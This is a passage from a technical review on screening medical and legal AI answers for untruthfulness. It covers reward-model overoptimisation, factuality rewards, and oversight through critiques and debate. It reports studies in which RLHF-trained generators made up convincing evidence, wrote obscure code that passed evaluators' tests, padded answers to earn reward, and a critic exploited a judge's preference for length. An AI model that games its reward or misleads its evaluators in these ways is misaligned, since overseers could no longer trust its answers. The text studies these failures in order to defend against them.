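where p is the share of answers that are true, a is the share of true answers that the model approves, and b is the share of false answers that it approves. With a = 90% and b = 30%, selection raises accuracy from 80% to 92% on a question the generator usually gets right. On a question it gets right only 10% of the time, selection raises accuracy to 25%, so three quarters of the selected answers are still false.

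### What experiments on overoptimisation measure

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" preference model in place of human annotators. They optimised answers against an imperfect imitation of the gold model and tracked the gold score. It rose at first, roughly with the square root of how far the generator had moved from its starting point, and then declined.

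The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two versions of the generator give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n selection, the conventional formula is

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for 16 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 8.0 for 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of adding preference data. They trained smaller preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each smaller model, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. This peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the growth was clearly slow.

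The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. This is less reassuring for an expert domain, where the errors most labellers share are more serious. The experiments also used a larger preference model as the gold standard, so they show when that model starts scoring the answers lower, not when the answers become false.

The effect of optimisation also depends on which outputs the preference model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a generator with a handful of possible outputs. When the scoring model overrated outputs that were initially rare, optimisation first raised true quality from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. When the model most overrated an output that was already common, quality fell from the start. A popular medical misconception could cause the same immediate decline, because the generator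 already repeats it often and the labellers already believe it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. That can't be true for every preference model, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a model which ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection. The same paper proves that such a model can still do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

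Generative preference models that judge fixed text more accurately can also be worse for training generators. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared models that reason before choosing between two stories against models that give only a verdict. The reasoning models agreed with a gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when used to train story generators, the verdict-only models produced the generator with the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average gap was 126 Elo points, meaning the gold judge would choose the verdict-only generator's story about 67% of the time.

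An earlier version of one reasoning model trained a stronger generator than a later version did, even though the earlier version agreed with the gold judge on fewer pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

The gold judge is a weak standard. Raychev and colleagues trained it on Reddit votes, and it gave only verdicts, which may have favoured the verdict-only models. In one comparison, the winning generator, at its peak, opened 94% of its outputs with the same line. A different language model judged 80 pairs of stories and preferred the verdict-only generator's story in 42, close to an even split. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that accuracy on a fixed test does not predict how a preference model behaves once a generator trains against it.

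### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training also makes errors harder for people to spot. In one task, the generator had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for its choice. In the other, it had to write working code to solve programming problems.

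The researchers trained the reading generator in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments on this task and once with a reward model trained on general chatbot rankings. They trained the programming generator without a preference model, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each program. For each task, people then judged answers to 250 questions from the generator before and after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. The ten student programmers had ten minutes per question and could run the code.

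The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper emphasises these rises, of 24.1 points on reading and 18.3 points on programming. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, which is worse than chance.

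After training, the reading generator made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The programming generator wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the generators became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

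Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen's generator. A screen that catches falsehoods a model was deliberately trained to produce may miss those that emerge from ordinary training.

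In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the experiment. They inspected the code and found that both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the generator's argument, but not the story. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

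The code cut the generator's passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o, which answered over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage. In the reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the trained generator chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the generator explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

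They then removed the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the generator learned so little, but it doesn't fully explain the original pattern.

The rerun didn't include the human study, so it is unknown whether the corrected generator would still mislead people. The generator was still wrong on 28% of questions, and those errors could be more or less convincing than before. The rerun also left out the task-specific reward model and the training on programming. For programming, the researchers only checked lengths, and found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

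Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended leaving the passage out of the reward model's input as realistic, because human evaluators can't check long documents either. The defence is weak if the results are meant as evidence about ordinary RLHF on reading questions, since a developer would normally let the reward model see the passage. Wen's team also didn't mention in their paper that the reward model couldn't see it.

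The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to expert domains. A preference model with no information about a rare drug interaction is much like one scoring an argument about a story it wasn't given. It can reward only how plausible the argument sounds, and Wen's human study suggests that a generator trained this way also becomes more convincing to people. The comparison isn't exact, since Wen's generator usually couldn't find the right answer, whereas a medical generator may be able to. The rerun suggests supplying the source text as a remedy, since this makes at least some claims checkable.

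### Rewards designed for factual accuracy

Developers could instead reward a generator for making claims that pass a fact check. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published methods that aim to do this, but could not fully reproduce any of them. None of the five made the same 8-billion-parameter model substantially more factual, and two lowered its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by about 18 and 25 points.

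Several of the rewards credited something easier to produce than accuracy. One method, FactGRPO, mainly uses

reward = S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one earns 9/11 = 0.82. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 19/21 = 0.90, although the false claim is still there.

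Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% of this method's biographies and call it reward hacking. But the other methods that produced long answers had filler at least as often. The reward clearly permits padding, though these figures don't show that it caused any.

The evidence that rewards favoured brevity is stronger. The FAITH method trained its generator on short questions and accepted any answer contained in the reference answer. The generator then wrote biographies of about one sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each. Before the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, these biographies had a higher share of supported claims than those from any other method, but they contained almost no information. Format also affected scores. FactGRPO's reward scored its own generator's answers higher only because the other methods' answers failed its format check.

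The comparison may understate what these methods can do. It used one training run per method and smaller training budgets than the original papers. FactGRPO, for example, ran for a tenth of the published number of steps. The automatic fact checker also counted true claims as unsupported when its web search found no evidence for them.

The main risk in screening is averaging over an answer's claims. A long medical answer could contain 19 correct statements and one that recommends a fatal dose, and a screen that measures the share of supported claims would score it at 95%. The screen needs to flag the answer based on its worst claim.

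### Questions the preference model knows nothing about

Optimisation can also reward errors on subjects outside a preference model's knowledge. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied what reward models predict for unfamiliar questions. They trained versions of Llama 2 to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the original Llama 2 did badly on it.

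The researchers varied only the labels on the unfamiliar training examples. When those examples were all correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to new answers on unfamiliar questions, whether right or wrong. When they were all wrong answers, it gave low scores.

Kang and colleagues explain this as a blind guess. A model that can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to certain questions can still reduce its training loss by predicting the average label of those answers. If 70% of the answers about rare diseases in its training data are correct, its best constant guess is 0.7, so a dangerous answer about a rare disease would also score about 0.7.

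The average level matters less in preference data, because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected answer. But by the same reasoning, the model should fall back on whatever predicted the labellers' choices on other unfamiliar questions, such as length or a confident tone. Kang's experiments didn't test this.

A test of one way to make the errors less harmful compared two reward models. One was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, which may have learned facts that Llama 2 didn't. The other, called conservative, was trained on Llama 2's own answers. Llama 2 tends to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so the conservative model's training data contained mostly low scores for them. An automatic fact checker scored both sets of answers, adding two points for each true fact and subtracting three for each false one.

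The first reward model greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar people and plots, while the conservative one did not. Generators trained against the conservative model stated far fewer false facts and about as many true ones.

A screen built this way would flag answers on subjects it hasn't learned, which is the safer error in medicine or law. But it would also send experts many sound answers about rare conditions to review. Switching to a generator that has learned more could make this worse, since more of its answers would concern facts the screening model hasn't learned.

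### Keeping the screen separate and testing it again

A developer should keep the screening model out of the generator's training. The developer should not use it as a reward model, or to select best-of-n outputs, filter training data, or choose between versions of the generator. Each of these uses selects for answers that the screening model overrates.

Screening a generator's text with a different preference model from the one used to train it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Two models trained on the same rankings by non-experts will probably overrate many of the same answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. A screening model trained on expert verdicts and built on a different language model should share fewer errors with the one used to train the generator.

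If the developer also controls how the generator's answers are selected, choosing from fewer candidates (a smaller n) reduces the optimization pressure. The developer can also draw at random from the high-scoring answers, favoring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this random selection on robots and reports a modest benefit. In one setting, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0%.

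A developer who buys a generator from another company may not know which preference model was used to train it, so they have to test the screen on that generator's current answers. They also have to repeat the test whenever the generator changes, including after a new version, new instructions or a larger n.

The test should include enough of the highest-scoring answers. In the worked example, only about 0.6% of unselected answers score above 4, so a random sample of 500 would contain about three. Dividing the answers into score bands and having experts judge the same number from each would show whether falsehoods become more common among the highest-scoring answers.

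The share of answers that the screen flags gives an earlier warning because measuring it requires no expert verdicts. In the example, the share drops from 23% to almost zero when the developer starts selecting the best of 100 answers. A drop after an update may mean that the generator has become more accurate or only that it has learned to score well, and developers need new expert verdicts to tell which.

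## Helping non-experts label better with critiques and debate

Training a screening model on expert judgments is the safest course, but few developers can pay specialists to judge tens of thousands of answers. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided. For a preference model, these methods aim to help lay labellers choose between two medical or legal answers more as an expert would. The help usually comes from a language model, which may make the same errors that the labels are supposed to expose.

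### Checking the help against experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such methods in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers now call it sandwiching, because the language model's knowledge of the subject lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts answer questions with the model's help, and researchers then use the experts or an answer key to measure how often those answers are right.

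Non-experts with assistance should label better than non-experts alone and better than the model alone. If they don't outperform the model, the developer could use its verdicts directly and save the cost of the labellers.

In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had participants talk with a language model while answering MMLU questions and questions about stories they could not fully read. The participants did better than both unassisted people and the model alone.

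Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern is also consistent with them giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting whatever the model said.

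A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if nobody catches a persuasive error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those 30 and on the other 70. Together they get 30 + 49 = 79 correct answers. This advantage shrinks as models learn what people know, and it is small in expert domains, where a lay labeller knows little.

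### What the labeller sees in each method

In England, the six-year limit for suing over an ordinary contract generally starts on the date of the breach. Suppose a builder broke such a contract eight years ago and the client found out four years ago. A language model generates the wrong answer that the client can still sue because the limit starts on the date of discovery. A lay labeller who reads only that answer has no particular reason to doubt it.

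In critique, a language model lists faults in the answer, and the labeller reads the list before judging. The model might point out that the time limit runs from the breach and cite section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980. The labeller can then check one claim instead of a whole answer. This assumes that the model finds the real fault and that the labeller can tell it from an invented one.

The first large experiments with critiques used material that ordinary readers could check. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed people model-written critiques of summaries, which helped them find about 50% more flaws than they found unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the method to model-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that critiques helped people find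 flaws in both summaries and code, but that critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Readers can check a complaint about a summary against the source, but a non-expert would find it harder to dismiss a false complaint about a legal limitation period.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the labeller may ask it questions. Most experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a labeller who always agrees will be right 50% of the time. The method relies on the labeller's questions to expose a weak case, but a consultant asked for the source of the discovery rule could cite section 32 of the same Act. That section delays the start of the time limit only in cases such as fraud or deliberate concealment, and the labeller may never learn of this condition if the consultant leaves it out. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline,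 because labellers in ordinary RLHF also see only the model's side.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks the winner. In the builder case, the opposing model could point out that section 32 doesn't apply because nobody concealed anything. The central assumption of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

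Debate can fail in two well-known ways. A dishonest debater may build an argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't show where it goes wrong. The right answer may also be hard to defend. *FindTheFlaws* gives the example of a model that picks the most likely next word from patterns it cannot explain. Debate training may reward the model for choosing a different word if that word is easier to justify. A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance might face the same problem against a fluent opponent.

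All three methods still depend on what the labeller can verify. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a falsehood, however the model responds. Suppose a draft brief cites 20 cases and one is invented. A labeller who looks up five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. The labeller loses that guarantee if the model chooses the five. An explanation that the labeller can't check doesn't count as evidence.

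More checks also make a sound brief more likely to fail. If a labeller gets each check right 95% of the time, a sound brief will pass five checks only 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove their results for assumed error rates and test their method only with language models in both roles, so the rates for human labellers are unknown.

### Lay judges on law and medicine

*Confirmation bias* tested lay judges who had help with questions on specialist subjects. In the first of its two studies, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, talked freely with a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot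 was right on three of each participant's four.

The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting everything the chatbot said.

Half of the participants had also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer, which resembles a single round of debate. They scored 73% and the other participants 69%, but an interaction test found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. When the chatbot was wrong, however, participants who had read both arguments were right more often. Recchia and colleagues did not plan that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but it covers the cases that matter most when screening for untruthful answers.

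Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. Suppose a generator gives 75 sound answers and 25 false ones. A labeller who accepts everything is right 75% of the time but catches no errors, so a preference model can't learn from those labels what a false answer looks like. A labeller who catches 15 of the false answers and wrongly rejects 20 sound ones is right only 70% of the time, but provides far more useful labels. Researchers who test assisted labelling should therefore report accuracy on false answers separately.

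The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant was right although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had changed to the correct answer. In 40, the participant had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These tactics are useful against an inconsistent model but would fail against one that repeated the same medical misconception every time.

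The second study gave people much more time. Its 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

The list did not help. People who received it scored 73%, and those who did not scored 74%. Experts thought that every list accompanying a wrong answer contained at least one question likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, so the problem was not simply bad advice. After their research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including its wrong ones.

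The paper connects these results with automation bias, the habit of assuming that a machine is right and paying too little attention to contrary evidence, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A labeller who reads the model's answer first is at risk of both. A developer could ask labellers to form their own view before they see the answer, but the participants in both studies had already done that.

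Having lay people research questions at length is also expensive. The freelancers earned at least $17.50 per question. Szymanski and colleagues paid dietitians and psychologists the equivalent of $3 for each pair of answers, although the experts' task was probably quicker.

### What debate did for 507 lay judges

The best recent evidence for debate comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited lay participants online and analysed 507 of their decisions across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Participants could not look anything up.

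Each participant first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans had or had not developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers used participants' existing beliefs rather than planting false ones, and randomly removed some responses where necessary to keep the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

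In the debate condition, they next read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy assigned to defend one of the statements. Both groups then chose again.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
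| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The rise in accuracy under debate is statistically significant, but the small fall under consultancy is not. Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did without making them more accurate, so it would mislead a developer who used labellers' confidence to weight their rankings.

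The changes of mind in the debate group suggest that its rise didn't come partly from people abandoning mistaken views and guessing, which could have raised accuracy because the group started below 50%. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 35% switched to the right answer, but only 11% of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. Guessing would have produced about 50% in both groups. In consultancy, 41% of those who started out wrong switched and 44% of those who started out right did, so the arguments moved people in both directions at similar rates.

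Even so, 57.6% accuracy is poor for labels. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among people with a true general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those with a false one. Most people in the second group still chose the wrong statement after reading a debate in which one side argued for the right one.

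In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before reading the debate. The difference was not significant, so it is unclear whether people learned something general or only which side to take on the original question.

Combining judges' answers did somewhat better. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate and afterwards put them into 72 groups of three. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident people more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, though the difference after the debate was only two groups.

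Letting people discuss the debate and then answer again did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Keeping only confident judgements was more effective. In the combined debate and discussion data, accuracy was 61% for all judgements and 75% for those with confidence of at least 85, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold. A developer who keeps only confident labels may have few left for the hardest questions.

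The choice of topics also limits how far the experiment's results apply to medicine and law. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them. For example, they counted as correct the general belief that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a specialist could reasonably dispute.

The false side may also have been unusually easy to refute. Each debater had to stay consistent with its general position, so one had to argue that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent only had to mention Concorde to refute this. Disputes over a drug interaction or the meaning of a statute are seldom so easy to settle.

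Language models gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of models did not improve accuracy. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered copies changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, although the difference was not always significant. A developer can't assume that a method that helps lay labellers will also help a cheap LLM judge that replaces them.

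### When debate gives better automatic labels

Elasky and colleagues examined when a model judge does benefit. A stronger model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the stronger model defended its answer. In the debate version, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for that view. No model was assigned a falsehood to defend, and the judge could always see the whole problem. Automatic tests determined which answers were actually correct.

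They scored the judges by macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. For one type of answer, such as wrong answers,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for correct ones. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge labels them all correct, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

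| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two results are consistent with no effect, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. This kind of improvement is needed for screening, because labelling a wrong answer as correct trains the preference model to reward it.

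Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful critic-judge pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often after reading the critic's statements, instead summarising the critic's disagreement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable overall.

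A developer can test both conditions before paying for a large set of labels. To test the first, the developer can have the critic and the unaided judge each mark a set of answers as true or false, then compare their marks with expert verdicts. To test the second, the developer can read a sample of the judge's explanations. With human labellers, the developer could similarly ask what they checked and what they found. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, so one independent critique of each answer may be enough.

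Models can also cooperate to resolve a disagreement instead of debating it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In each round, both models looked for the specific premise or step behind their disagreement. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, a much weaker model gave the final verdict.

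The judge's average accuracy was 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. It was 57.0% when the judge saw two sets of arguments with no exchange between the models, and 19.6% without any help.

However, the two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted their answer, so it offered almost no protection when they agreed on a wrong one. The better model in each pair had also been right on 64.6% of these questions before any discussion, so always trusting that model would have beaten the new method. But a developer would again need expert verdicts to know which model was better. The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth.

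Debate may matter more once a generator starts training against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a generator on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from a model instead of people.) Without a critic, the generator learned to get wrong solutions approved, and its accuracy rose and then fell. When the researchers added a critic that received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, accuracy stayed near its peak.

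The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The share of the gap that debate recovered was therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

In early runs, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults in full. They think this kind of exploitation will probably happen by default unless developers restrict the players. Human judges may be just as vulnerable, since the surgeons in the CLR-voyance study almost always chose the longer answer.

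### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A labeller may reject a false answer about a builder's contract because the critic complained about its tone, without noticing that it gets a date wrong. The label is correct, but the labeller won't catch the next false answer this way if it is politely written. Most experiments count only verdicts, so they can't distinguish this labeller from one who understood the mistake.

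*FindTheFlaws* contains five datasets of long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was right or identified the errors in its reasoning. Some of the flawed solutions came from models told to introduce mistakes, and human reviewers checked these and sometimes rewrote them.

Researchers can use these annotations to test whether a critic names the real flaw, whether the labeller rejects the answer because of that flaw, and whether a debater defending the truth does so with true statements. A debater might successfully defend a correct diagnosis by inventing a clinical trial, and researchers who counted only verdicts would record that as a success. On some of the tasks, experts still found errors better than the best models tested in 2025, so experts in a sandwiching experiment on those tasks could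 show what the models missed.

### From assisted labels to a preference model

A preference model can learn from labels that are not very accurate. Suppose labellers pick the true answer 57.6% of the time, as they did after debate, and make their mistakes at random. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts their choices best when the true answer scores ln(0.576/0.424) = 0.31 points higher than the false one. If the network can distinguish true answers from false ones, it can rank every pair correctly even though the labellers were wrong 42.4% of the time.

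But a lead of 0.31 points is small. If the same labellers' preference for a confident tone adds 0.4 points, a confident false answer will outscore a hesitant true one. Labels that were right 90% of the time would give the true answer a lead of 2.2 points, which is larger than several such biases combined.

Weak-to-strong generalisation is when a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than the supervisor. This could happen in medicine and law if the model already knows more than the labellers. But a more capable model can also learn the labellers' shared errors more exactly.

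Burns and colleagues tested the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with small language models standing in for the human supervisors. Larger models trained on the small models' labels usually outperformed the small models. The results were weakest on the preference data used for ChatGPT, where the larger models typically recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy gap between the small models and large models trained on the original labels. For example, if a small model predicts 60% of preferences correctly and a large model trained on the original labels predicts 75%, recovering a tenth of the gap means reaching 61.5%. Even full recovery would have meant matching ordinary human preferences rather than expert verdicts.

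Experiments on assisted judging generally measure only how often judges are right. Carro, Recchia, Elasky and Jiang all did this, and none of them trained a preference model on the judgements and compared its scores with expert verdicts. Kenton's team did use the verdicts for training, but they trained a generator.

Some of the gain from debate could be lost when a preference model is trained on the resulting labels. A labeller who has read a debate knows that section 32 requires concealment. An ordinary scoring preference model receives only the question and the answer, so it has to learn to prefer the right answer without seeing the debate. It can do this if its original training already covered the point. If the question is about a rare drug interaction that wasn't in that training, the model may learn nothing from the improved label that carries over to other questions.

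A developer could measure how much accuracy a preference model loses when it learns from lay rather than expert labels, and how much of that loss critiques or debate recover, by training three copies of the model on the same pairs of answers. One copy would learn from unaided lay labels, another from lay labels given after a critique or debate, and the third from expert labels. The developer would then test all three on new pairs that experts had judged. If their pairwise accuracies were 70%, 74% and 80%, the critiques or debate would have recovered 40% of the accuracy lost by using unaided lay labels.

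The developer should also compare sets of labels that cost the same. If an assisted lay label costs $6 and an expert label costs $12, that means comparing 2,000 assisted labels with 1,000 expert ones. The smaller expert set may still produce the better screen.

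## Giving the model evidence and explicit criteria

Even when trained on better labels, an ordinary preference model scores an answer using only the question and the answer itself. A developer can instead give the model the relevant statute or clinical guideline, or have it grade the answer against a list of points that a doctor has written. They can also train a separate score for truthfulness, or have a model check the answer one claim at a time. These methods need experts at different stages and miss different errors.

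### Comparing an answer with its sources

Many medical and legal chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages about the question and a language model answers from them. A contextual preference model also reads those passages. It should prefer answers that the passages support or, when the passages don't settle the question, a reply that says so.

General-purpose preference models are very bad at the second task. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) tested several on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 answer pairs that Xu and colleagues built for this purpose. When the passages lacked the answer, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters preferred the honest refusal only 8% of the time and one with 27 billion did so 23% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A screen built on either model would usually rate an invented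 answer above an admission that the answer isn't in the documents. This is an extreme form of the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues measured.

Coman and colleagues then built training pairs from a large public set of search queries. To create hard cases, they kept some questions whose documents were on topic but lacked a passage needed for the answer. Several language models answered the questions, and another, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer addressed the question and agreed with the documents. Trained on only 4,000 of these pairs, their best preference model reached 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7% for the best general-purpose one. On questions that the passages couldn't answer, their four models scored between 66% and 83%.

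When the researchers trained the same models on the same kind of pairs without the passages, accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%. Wen's reward model for the reading task also scored arguments without receiving the story they were about.

### Pairs about Victorian criminal law

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. Their benchmark, LegalRewardBench, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Huang and colleagues.

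The researchers started with 100 questions that experts had written about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each came with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal handbook. For every question, they assembled six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, with everything on the same topic removed. The distractors were random passages or ones with similar keywords or similar meaning.

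Four language models answered each question from each set, which gave 2,400 answers. A fifth model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each answer as an attempt or a refusal. It also judged whether each attempt was supported by the passages, correct and complete, in that order of priority. The first difference between two answers decided which was better. If the supporting passage was missing, a refusal ranked above any attempt. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs.

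| What decides the pair | Pairs | Length of better answer | Length of worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence present, an attempt beats a refusal | 610 | 94 tokens | 11 tokens |
| Evidence missing, a refusal beats an attempt | 347 | 12 tokens | 104 tokens |
| Evidence present, one attempt is better supported, correct or more complete | 263 | 77 tokens | 78 tokens |

More than three quarters of the pairs therefore test whether to answer at all, and only 56 test whether the legal conclusion is correct. When the evidence was present, even a wrong attempt ranked above a refusal, and about a fifth of those attempts were labeled as having some fault. This ranking rule suits a chatbot that refuses too often, but a screen for untruthful answers should score a wrong answer below a refusal.

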